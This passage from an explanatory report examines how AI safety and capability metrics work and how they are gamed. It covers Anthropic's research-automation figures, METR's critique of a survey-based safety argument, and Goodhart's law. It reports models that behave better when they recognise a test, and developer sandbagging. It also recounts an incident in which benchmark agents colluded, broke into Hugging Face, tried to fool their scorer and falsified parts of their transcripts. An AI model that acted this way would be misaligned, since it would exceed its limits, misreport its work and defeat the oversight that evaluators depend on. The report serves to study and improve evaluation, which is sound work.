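The calculation works only while the ratio of catastrophes to near misses stays the same. If the company added a safeguard that reduced it to one catastrophe per 10,000 near misses, then 100 near misses a year would represent half the original risk, despite being five times as many. A more capable model could raise the ratio by succeeding in more of its attempts. Investigating what kept each near miss from becoming a catastrophe is therefore at least as useful as counting them. Near misses can also go undetected,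 like other incidents, and staff are probably less likely to report something that did no damage.

Trials use intermediate outcomes for a similar reason. So few participants completed the core tasks in the 2025 trial that the intermediate steps they reached provided much more information. Again, someone has to estimate how the intermediate outcome relates to the harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is informed guesswork, but it is plausible that the risk would rise by less than the uplift, since an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

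## What if the three kinds of measure disagree?

By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude models were writing most of the company's code, yet Anthropic did not think that AI had made its research twice as fast. Both can be true, and the difference matters because safety frameworks treat the automation of AI research as a risk. A company whose models do more and more of the work of building their successors could progress faster than its staff can check.

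### Anthropic's own figures

Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share of work that Claude "leads" comes from an index Anthropic released in September, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The estimate of overall speed comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, according to an article on Webull.

| Kind of measure | Figure | Date |
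|---|---|---|
| Output | Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged | May 2026 |
| Output | The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | April to June 2026 |
| Output | Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development work | August 2026 |
| Efficiency | Claude made a training program run about 52 times faster, up from about 3 times a year earlier | April 2026 |
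| Outcome | AI had made research significantly faster, but not twice as fast | August 2026 |

The 80% figure is a share of lines of code, not of working time. Anthropic considers it conservative, because the company can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people. But it calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

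For the 26% figure, Anthropic had its own models rate internal work records, including Slack messages, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement. From the same ratings, Anthropic could have reported 26% (the share at level 4), more than 90% (level 3 or above) or zero (level 5). The level 4 share was under 1% in February, and the rise is easier to trust if the same model rated both months' records.

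The 52-fold figure comes from a test in which Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and tries to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. The speed-up measures how efficiently the finished program uses a computer. It shows that Claude is very good at one kind of research task, but not how quickly Anthropic's research moves.

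Anthropic points out that the speed-up also depends on how much room for improvement the original program left. Gains are far smaller on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project that has long been speeding up a similar kind of program. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, reports that people had been achieving speed-ups of roughly 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. When METR gave AI models a computing budget of up to $10,000, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 managed 1 to 1.5%, and two older models made no real progress. Most of the difference from the 52-fold figure probably comes from the starting code, although different models produced that figure.

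The last row of the table is the closest to an outcome, although faster research is only a step towards harm. It is also the least direct of these figures, because Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". By August it had become less confident about the overall pace because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show further improvement.

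### How a bottleneck reconciles the figures

Speeding up one part of a job has a limited effect if the other parts take as long as before. In computing, this is known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Here f is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them coding. If coding becomes 8 times faster, it takes 6.25 hours instead of 50. The other 50 hours don't change, so the project takes 56.25 hours and the overall speed-up is about 1.8 times.

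| Share of work sped up (f) | 4 times faster | 8 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

If AI speeds up only half of the work, even instant coding can't do more than double the overall pace. If AI makes the work it affects eight times faster, it has to affect at least 57% of the total to double the overall pace. Anthropic's published figures don't include the share of work that AI speeds up. The share of code that Claude writes is a poor substitute, because an engineer might spend a tenth of the week typing code and the rest planning, reviewing and waiting for results.

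Anthropic has already hit this kind of bottleneck. Its engineers now produce so much code that human review slows them down, and its staff have more project ideas than the company can pursue.

The table also shows why a slow overall pace shouldn't be too reassuring. Once AI does its part of the work almost instantly, further gains in coding speed barely change the overall pace, but each extra task that AI takes over increases it a lot. Raising AI's share of the work from 80% to 90% doubles the maximum speed-up from 5 times to 10. An outcome measure could therefore stay below a threshold for years and then cross it quickly, even if output measures rise the whole time.

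How soon that happens depends partly on whether AI can take over research judgement. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude seems to be getting better at catching bad decisions, but this is weak evidence that it could replace researchers who make good ones.

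### How far can the formula be trusted?

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is hard to reconcile with that. If engineers used to spend half their time on code and the mix stayed fixed, they could complete at most twice as many projects, and so merge at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means they now write more code per project, or take on projects that involve more code.

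Both are likely. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers' finished changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so the fixes didn't bring Anthropic's research forward by four years.

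A more flexible formula lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. In one that economists call Cobb-Douglas, with equal weight on each input, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much output per researcher, compared with 1.8 times under the bottleneck formula. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. The result therefore depends about as much on the choice of formula and the adjustment for wordier code as on the eightfold figure.

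#### The claimed fourfold gain

Anthropic also asked its staff directly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a sceptical reply from an AI safety research organisation. It argues that a "fourfold" gain could mean several different things:

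- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything 4 times faster, including thinking and meetings.
- AI is as useful as having 4 times as many employees, which is worth much less.
- Last week's work would have taken 4 times as long without AI.

The last of these can be true even if research is no faster. A researcher might spend 30 hours on her usual work without AI and 10 hours supervising Claude as it builds charts that would have taken her 130 hours by hand. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 160 hours instead of 40. But if the charts are hardly worth having, her research has barely benefited. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, and it expects the true gain was somewhat lower than 4.

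Redwood's best guess for the first meaning is about 1.55 times, which it holds with low confidence. It also offers a rough way to convert a gain in labour into faster AI progress. Research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on people, and some progress comes simply from training larger models. If computing power doesn't change:

speed-up in AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

Here L is how many times faster everyone works. If L is 4, progress is about 1.75 times as fast, and if L is 1.55, it is about 1.2 times as fast. The 2.8 from the Cobb-Douglas calculation makes progress 1.5 times as fast. On this model, even a generous reading of Anthropic's code figures is consistent with its claim that progress has not doubled.

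The exponent is a guess, though, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Over that range, a true fourfold gain in labour would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, so the speedup could fall above or below a threshold set at a doubling.

The two organisations disagree more sharply about how close the threshold is. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was 4, that implies an uplift of about 40, whereas Redwood Research thinks about 5 would be enough. The disagreement might disappear if Anthropic published the definition behind its number. For instance, if the survey mostly reflects enthusiasm, a reported uplift of 40 might correspond to an actual uplift of 5.

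Outsiders can do little to settle a disagreement between the measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Evidence from other software companies

More data is available on ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues usually review before merging. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

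The company reached its target of doubling output in the tenth month. By then it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, so a very high share of AI-written work can accompany only this much growth, even at a company with unusually good conditions for AI, including unlimited use of the tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience. The gain was mostly in newer code, with very little in the oldest.

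He and colleagues checked whether developers had met the target by gaming it. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality held up in the short term. That may be a good trade for a company selling business software, but it is more worrying at a frontier AI company, where reviewers may be looking for sabotage or subtle flaws that nobody would notice for months.

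*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found a similar pattern in a study of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and that share held steady throughout the study. For "fleet operators", the paper's term for contributors whose work showed much stronger signs of automation, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so part of the gap predates them. Ordinary AI-assisted pull requests received less review than others in the raw figures, but that gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor.

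Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Downloads are much closer to an outcome than lines of code are, but they also depend on demand for more software, so they could stay flat even if developers had become far more productive.

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known case of people misjudging how much AI helps them. METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much current models help. A later study, cited by He and colleagues, found that 16,223 Microsoft engineers produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. The METR trial is still a good reason to distrust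 surveys in which developers estimate their own gains.

### METR's review of a survey-based safety argument

Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 Risk Report to argue that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. SmarterX reports that in one of these tests, Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster, well above the 300-times speed-up that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of human work.

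The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified several problems with the survey.

The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. A 40% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold within three months is not a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

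The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could nudge people towards lower estimates.

Five of the 16 people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with the eleven whose answers implied less risk. Some of the five may well have misunderstood the question, but some of the eleven may have too. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no reason in them to suspect strong pressure.

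Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one never gave a direct answer, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants thought the chance was below 50% and one had not answered.

METR listed the small number of respondents as a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff and had all said no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if most employees were wrong about the model in the same way.

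METR also found a gap in the argument that even a perfect survey would not have closed. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could speed up research enormously without doing so. METR gives the example of AI carrying out every experiment while people choose the overall direction. By the bottleneck formula, if choosing the direction took 10% of researchers' time and AI did the rest instantly, research would be 10 times faster. So all 16 employees could have been right that the model couldn't replace a researcher, even if the company was moving towards the danger it was trying to rule out.

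METR produced two versions of its review. The original assesses the Risk Report as Anthropic first wrote it. The updated version leaves out the complaint about the missing answer and a minor one about wording, because METR expected Anthropic to correct both. An appendix to the updated version still describes both problems, but METR recommends reading the original.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original Risk Report. Evidence from public use isn't available before a model is released, so the next release decision will need better evidence from inside the company. METR suggested tracking how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use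 computing power and how much Anthropic spends on different inputs to research. Both measures could give earlier warning than a survey.

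## How do developers, evaluators and models game the metrics?

Gaming a metric means improving the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. It doesn't require dishonesty, because a series of defensible choices can have the same effect if they all happen to favour the person making them. For example, Anthropic followed up only the survey answers that implied more risk, so any correction was likely to lower its estimate.

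### Why metrics fail under pressure

Goodhart's law began in 1975 as the narrower observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control a system. The psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people try to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, thinks Campbell probably discovered the problem first. Campbell described people exploiting a metric, while Goodhart described relationships that collapse when the rules change.

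*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts anything that scores above a cut-off.

The simplest variant, which they call regressional, is selection on noise:

metric = goal + noise

A high score usually reflects both quality and luck, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. A developer that tests ten versions of a safeguard and releases the one that blocked the most attacks should expect it to block somewhat fewer in use. That version may still be the best choice, but its score overstates its performance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no metric is exact.

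In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. People who can answer difficult virology troubleshooting questions have usually spent years in a laboratory and could probably help a beginner. OpenAI's o3 beat most expert virologists on such questions, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear benefit from chatbots on its core tasks. A high score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person, because a model can achieve it without any laboratory experience.

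The causal variant occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so an automatic grader trained on human preferences may learn to reward length. Developers who train a model to score well with the grader then get longer answers that are no better.

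The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Similarly, a company that paid testers for every jailbreak they reported could receive many trivial rewordings of the same one. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argued that its experiments were unlikely to capture this variant because the models involved were too weak to actively manipulate a metric, but warned that later models might be able to.

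The harm from selecting models by their scores depends on how large the metric's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. The top-scoring model is probably still a good one if scoring mistakes are never worth more than a point or two, but if a loophole gives full marks to any model that finds it, the top of the ranking may consist of models that found it. One large exploitable flaw in a safety benchmark can therefore matter more than many small inaccuracies.

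### What each kind of measure invites

Output, efficiency and outcome measures are calculated differently, so people can game them in different ways. The best method also depends on whether they want a high or a low number.

| Kind of measure | To make a product or safeguard look good | To make a dangerous capability or its effects look small |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Train on the test, add easy items, publish the best run | Use weak prompts, choose very hard tasks, publish the lowest run |
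| Efficiency | Pick a flattering budget, leave out some of the costs | Stop at a small budget, include every conceivable cost |
| Outcome | Look for fewer incidents, define them narrowly, dispute their cause | Run an uplift trial that is too small to detect an effect |

Training on the test can happen by accident. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in the model's training data, as Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) note in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In a subtler version, described by Branford and Kraft (2026) in *The Benchmark Trap*, developers who want high scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench are thought to choose training examples that closely resemble its tasks. The test itself stays out of the training data, but the effect can be similar to memorising the answers.

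Adding easy items to a test can raise an output measure, such as refusal rate, without any change to the model. If a model refuses 80 of 100 carefully disguised harmful requests and 99 of 100 blunt ones, adding the blunt requests to a test of the disguised ones raises its refusal rate from 80% to 89.5% and may make the test look more thorough.

An efficiency measure is a ratio, so people can game its numerator or its denominator. Suppose again that an agent costs $5 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, or $12.50 per success. A company selling the agent could leave out the cost of failed attempts and report $5. Someone arguing that the agent is too expensive for criminals to use could halve its success rate with poor prompts and report $25.

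Limits on efficiency measures can also become targets. Manheim gives the example of caps on airline crews' duty hours. Once airlines had to log these hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible, and crews may now work more than before. Similarly, if a rule required safeguards to withstand 100 hours of expert attack, some developers might stop improving theirs once they reached 100 hours.

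Outcome measures, such as incident counts, are harder to game by training a model, but a developer that keeps the records can lower the count by monitoring less closely or defining incidents more narrowly. If an incident means confirmed damage to a customer, an agent that escapes from a test environment and gets caught would not count. The developer can also argue that an attacker would have succeeded without its model, and often nobody can prove otherwise.

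#### When a low score permits release

A developer that hopes to show that its model can't help with a cyberattack is tempted to test less thoroughly, not to train on the test, since training on it would raise the score. Gasser and colleagues compare this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the aim was also a low reading. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected when an emissions test was under way and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The US Environmental Protection Agency learned of this in 2015.

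*Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI equivalent, in which the developers of a cybersecurity agent change its instructions so that it gives wrong answers when outsiders test its hacking ability. Fan and colleagues call this developer sandbagging.

Weak elicitation can produce the same low score without any secret software. Intent is also much harder to prove, because a tester who used mediocre prompts may not have thought of better ones. If an outsider later gets a much higher score from the same model, that shows the original score was too low, but doesn't prove it was deliberate.

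### Publishing the best of many runs

Selection on noise is the easiest form of gaming to quantify. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 3 points (1.54 standard errors) above the true value.

| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score |
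|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

The first few extra variants cause most of the distortion, so a limit of ten would still allow most of what a hundred would cause.

Variants usually differ in quality, and then some of the winner's lead is real:

real share of the lead = variance in true quality ÷ (variance in true quality + variance of the noise)

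If true quality and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-scoring of ten variants will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be luck. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks and publishing only the new score removes this bias and requires only one more test.

Selective reporting can have a much larger effect on a decision than on a score. For example, if a rule permitted release only when a model completed less than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, a model with a true rate of 22% should fail. With a standard error of 2 percentage points, a single test would wrongly clear the model about 16% of the time. A developer that could run ten independent tests and report only the lowest result would get a passing score about 82% of the time.

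#### The Chatbot Arena case

The best-documented example of selective reporting involves Chatbot Arena, a commercial leaderboard created in 2023. Users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote on which is better. The site uses these votes to rank models, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

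"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that the Arena had an undisclosed policy of letting a few companies test many variants in private, publish the best and withdraw the rest. Meta had 27 private variants on the Arena in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models. According to Branford and Kraft, Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, has since said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Readers could easily have assumed that one model had achieved all the published scores.

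Private testing also gave companies data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) together received less than a third. Singh and colleagues tested how much training on this data helps. When they raised its share of the training mixture from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with prompts similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that companies could use the data to do much better on Arena-style questions, but not that they did so or that the trained model improved at anything else.

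Many of the researchers behind the study work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained to the organisers that they showed one of its models to users too rarely. The paper discloses this. Cohere also entered private variants to measure the benefit of multiple submissions. Cohere's commercial interest is a reason to check the analysis, but much of the underlying data is public.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Publishing everything seems more important than the limit, because readers who know that a score is the best of 27 can discount it.

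The Arena measures which answers people prefer, so the case doesn't show that anyone has hidden the results of a safety test. But outsiders could detect the selection because the Arena's contests leave public traces. They probably couldn't tell if a company ran ten versions of an internal test and reported only one.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also distort a metric without help from its developer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

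A rise like this could look like progress on safety. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10% of situations, except that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. The measured failure rate is then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in use but never fails a test it recognises. If it recognises 2% of tests, its measured failure rate is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%, so the model appears about a fifth safer even though its behaviour in use hasn't changed. If it recognises 80%, the measured rate is only 2%.

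Real models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Fan and colleagues gave 17 models harmful requests with different clues that they were being evaluated. Another AI model checked whether each model's written reasoning mentioned being tested. It agreed with human labels in 95% of a sample of 400 cases. The table shows some results for 313 forbidden prompts combined with a simple role-play jailbreak.

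| Model | Safe responses, no clue | Safe responses, told of the test | Tests recognised, no clue | Tests recognised, told of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 3% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 6% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 12% | 0% | 8% |

Larger models generally reacted more strongly, and Fan and colleagues found almost no such behaviour below a certain size. Models given records of their recent evaluations were 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test as models without them. Recognising a test didn't always change a model's behaviour. With these records, DeepSeek-R1 recognised 92% of the tests but gave a safe response to only 7%.

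Fan and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, recognise tests an average of 16 percentage points more often than other models. The evidence for this is mixed, since in the DeepSeek pair the ordinary model reacted more strongly than the reasoning model when told of the test.

The most dramatic figures in this study don't show how far published safety scores are inflated. When models were told of the test, the instructions also described its theme, metrics and possible consequences, which may have hinted that they should behave well. Without any clue, no model mentioned a test in more than 12% of cases on these prompts. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and the study used open-weight models from early 2025 or before. Current frontier models are much more capable and may recognise far more tests.

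Fan and colleagues point out that a model can easily underperform on a capability test but rarely exceeds its normal ability, because it can't show skills it lacks. On a safety test, a model that changes its behaviour is more likely to look safer than it is. Both errors make a model look less dangerous. Fan and colleagues avoid calling this behaviour strategic, because a model might pick it up from training data about people who behave differently when watched. Whether the behaviour is strategic matters for predicting what the model will do next, but the score is wrong in both cases.

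Testers can vary the clues a model gets about whether it is being evaluated. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B could see its evaluation history, it gave safe responses 58% of the time. When its instructions also suggested that nobody was evaluating it, that fell to 20%. Reporting both numbers would be more informative than reporting either alone, because the gap shows how much the result depends on what the model can infer about its situation.

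#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

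Mistakes in the ExploitGym benchmark contributed to this. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be used to break into the target. A broken task usually adds only a small error to a score, but these agents were trained to succeed, and cheating was the only way to pass.

In their reasoning, the agents also assumed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and they spent much of their joint effort trying to evade that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't implemented one.

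These agents were trying to raise their scores on a test of dangerous capability, whereas sandbagging would have made them look less capable. Counting a successful cheat as a solved task would have overstated their ability to do that task, but counting it as a failure would have hidden the fact that they could attack a real company. METR had faced a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. It is probably best to report cheating separately, as evidence about both the model's behaviour and its abilities.

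The incident also weakens the assumption that testers can rely on an agent's own records, because the agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their data also lacked a small share of the relevant activity. These limits make the exact counts uncertain, but the conclusion about the scorer is based on a large volume of messages and reasoning, in which attempts to fool the evaluation are a dominant theme.

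### Designing metrics that are harder to game

Manheim discusses defences including secrecy, randomisation, combining several measures, and choosing the details of the metric after the people being assessed have acted. Each makes gaming harder, but most also make the results harder to check or compare.

Secrecy works best against training on the test. If an evaluator keeps its tasks private, developers know the subject but not the questions. But outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are any good, and broken ones may go unnoticed for longer. Secrets also leak or become guessable with repeated use, so Manheim recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it. Secrecy can also prompt models to investigate how they are scored, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did when they were uncertain about the scorer.

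If an evaluator chooses tasks at random, nobody knows in advance which ones will count. The evaluator might draw 100 tasks from a pool of 1,000 for each test. If two models each solve about half of their tasks but get different samples, the standard error on the gap between them is about 7 percentage points, so a real difference of 5 points would be hard to detect. Giving both models the same random sample makes the comparison more precise, but the evaluator then has to keep the sample secret from the second developer until its model has been tested.

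Using several measures together makes it harder to improve one at the expense of the rest. Pairing refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests already works this way. Extra measures help much less if they share a weakness, for example if the same lenient AI grader scores all of them. Adding tests also causes more false alarms if a model must pass every one. A safe model with a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests has a 23% chance of failing at least one.

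An evaluator could choose the tasks or their weights after the developer has finished the model, which Manheim calls post hoc specification. The developer couldn't optimise for choices not yet made, but the evaluator could pick whichever metric supports the conclusion it prefers. Researchers who run uplift trials name their main outcome in advance to prevent this.

Manheim proposes fixing the process in advance and having an uninvolved third party make the few choices left for later, such as which parts of an agreed set to include. For a frontier model, the evaluator could publish a pool of task types and a scoring rule, and a third party could draw the final tasks after the developer submits the model. This seems like the best compromise for tests that decide whether a model is released, though the developer would get feedback late and couldn't be sure beforehand of meeting the standard.

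None of these defences does much about weak elicitation when the developer runs the test itself. The developer can still put little effort into prompting the model, even if the task is secret and randomly chosen. The defences also don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Preventing that requires tasks that look like real use. Manheim suggests an easier step that helps with all of these problems, which is to ask how someone would game a metric before adopting it. For an ExploitGym-style test, this would include asking what an agent might do if its task turned out to be impossible.

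### Is measurement itself the trap?

Gasser and colleagues argue that better tests can't solve the problem because the evaluations and the models belong to the same system, under the same competitive pressure. They say every metric will decay as developers and models adapt to it, so replacing a benchmark with a harder one helps only for a short time.

They want oversight bodies to monitor the metrics as well as the models. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. Every major evaluation framework would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. They also want structured reviews of who is being harmed and what would count as failure, involving independent researchers and the people affected, instead of checks on whether a system has hit a predetermined number.

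Their claim that metrics inevitably decay is too strong. They write that models learn from an evaluation while it is happening, but most models' weights don't change during a test. A score influences a model only if the developer trains on it or uses it to choose between versions. A private test that an outsider runs once has little effect on the model, although records of past evaluations can affect a model with memory, as Fan and colleagues found. Decay is a much bigger problem for public benchmarks that companies use to advertise.

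Expiry dates are still a good idea, since they would force someone to check. The structured reviews have a more serious drawback. A company can argue indefinitely about whether a review considered the right concerns, while it is much easier to show that the company missed a published number.

Branford and Kraft are more concerned with who controls the benchmarks. They argue that a few wealthy institutions decide what counts as progress, and that other researchers must work towards those goals to get recognition. The public can't inspect the tests, so it has to take the scores on trust. They cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems funded by OpenAI. OpenAI kept the partnership secret until it announced its o3 model's results, and it promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft see such cases as part of a wider structure that can cause harm even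 when individual researchers act reasonably.

The unequal distribution of the Arena's data supports the claim that powerful companies gain an advantage from controlling or influencing benchmarks. The benchmarks may still be accurate, since a test funded by a company with a stake in the results can be well designed. In safety evaluation, the argument applies most strongly to the choice of what to measure. If developers and a few institutes choose the threat models, harms that worry other people may never be measured, and more accurate scoring wouldn't fix that.

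If metrics were abandoned, the same people would still make the decisions, and everyone else would have less to check. Expert judgement can be gamed too, as Anthropic's survey showed. METR could identify the survey's flaws only because it could examine the questions and count the answers. Gasser and colleagues don't call for abandoning measurement either. Their example of a misleading instrument is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose mirror passed its tests before launch because the testing equipment was miscalibrated. The blurred images revealed the mistake, and because the error was consistent, engineers could work out its cause and correct for it.

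Manheim agrees that a bad metric can be worse than none, but thinks people can often keep measuring without rewarding the result. A manager can use performance figures to decide who needs help instead of who gets a bonus, which gives staff less reason to distort them. Safety metrics can't all work this way, because a threshold that never affects a release is pointless. But an evaluator could keep some measures out of the release decision and use them to check the measures that do affect it. If a model's scores kept improving on the tests that decide its release but not on similar tests that don't, the most likely explanation would be that someone, or the model, had adapted to those particular tests.

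## How is a metric audited?

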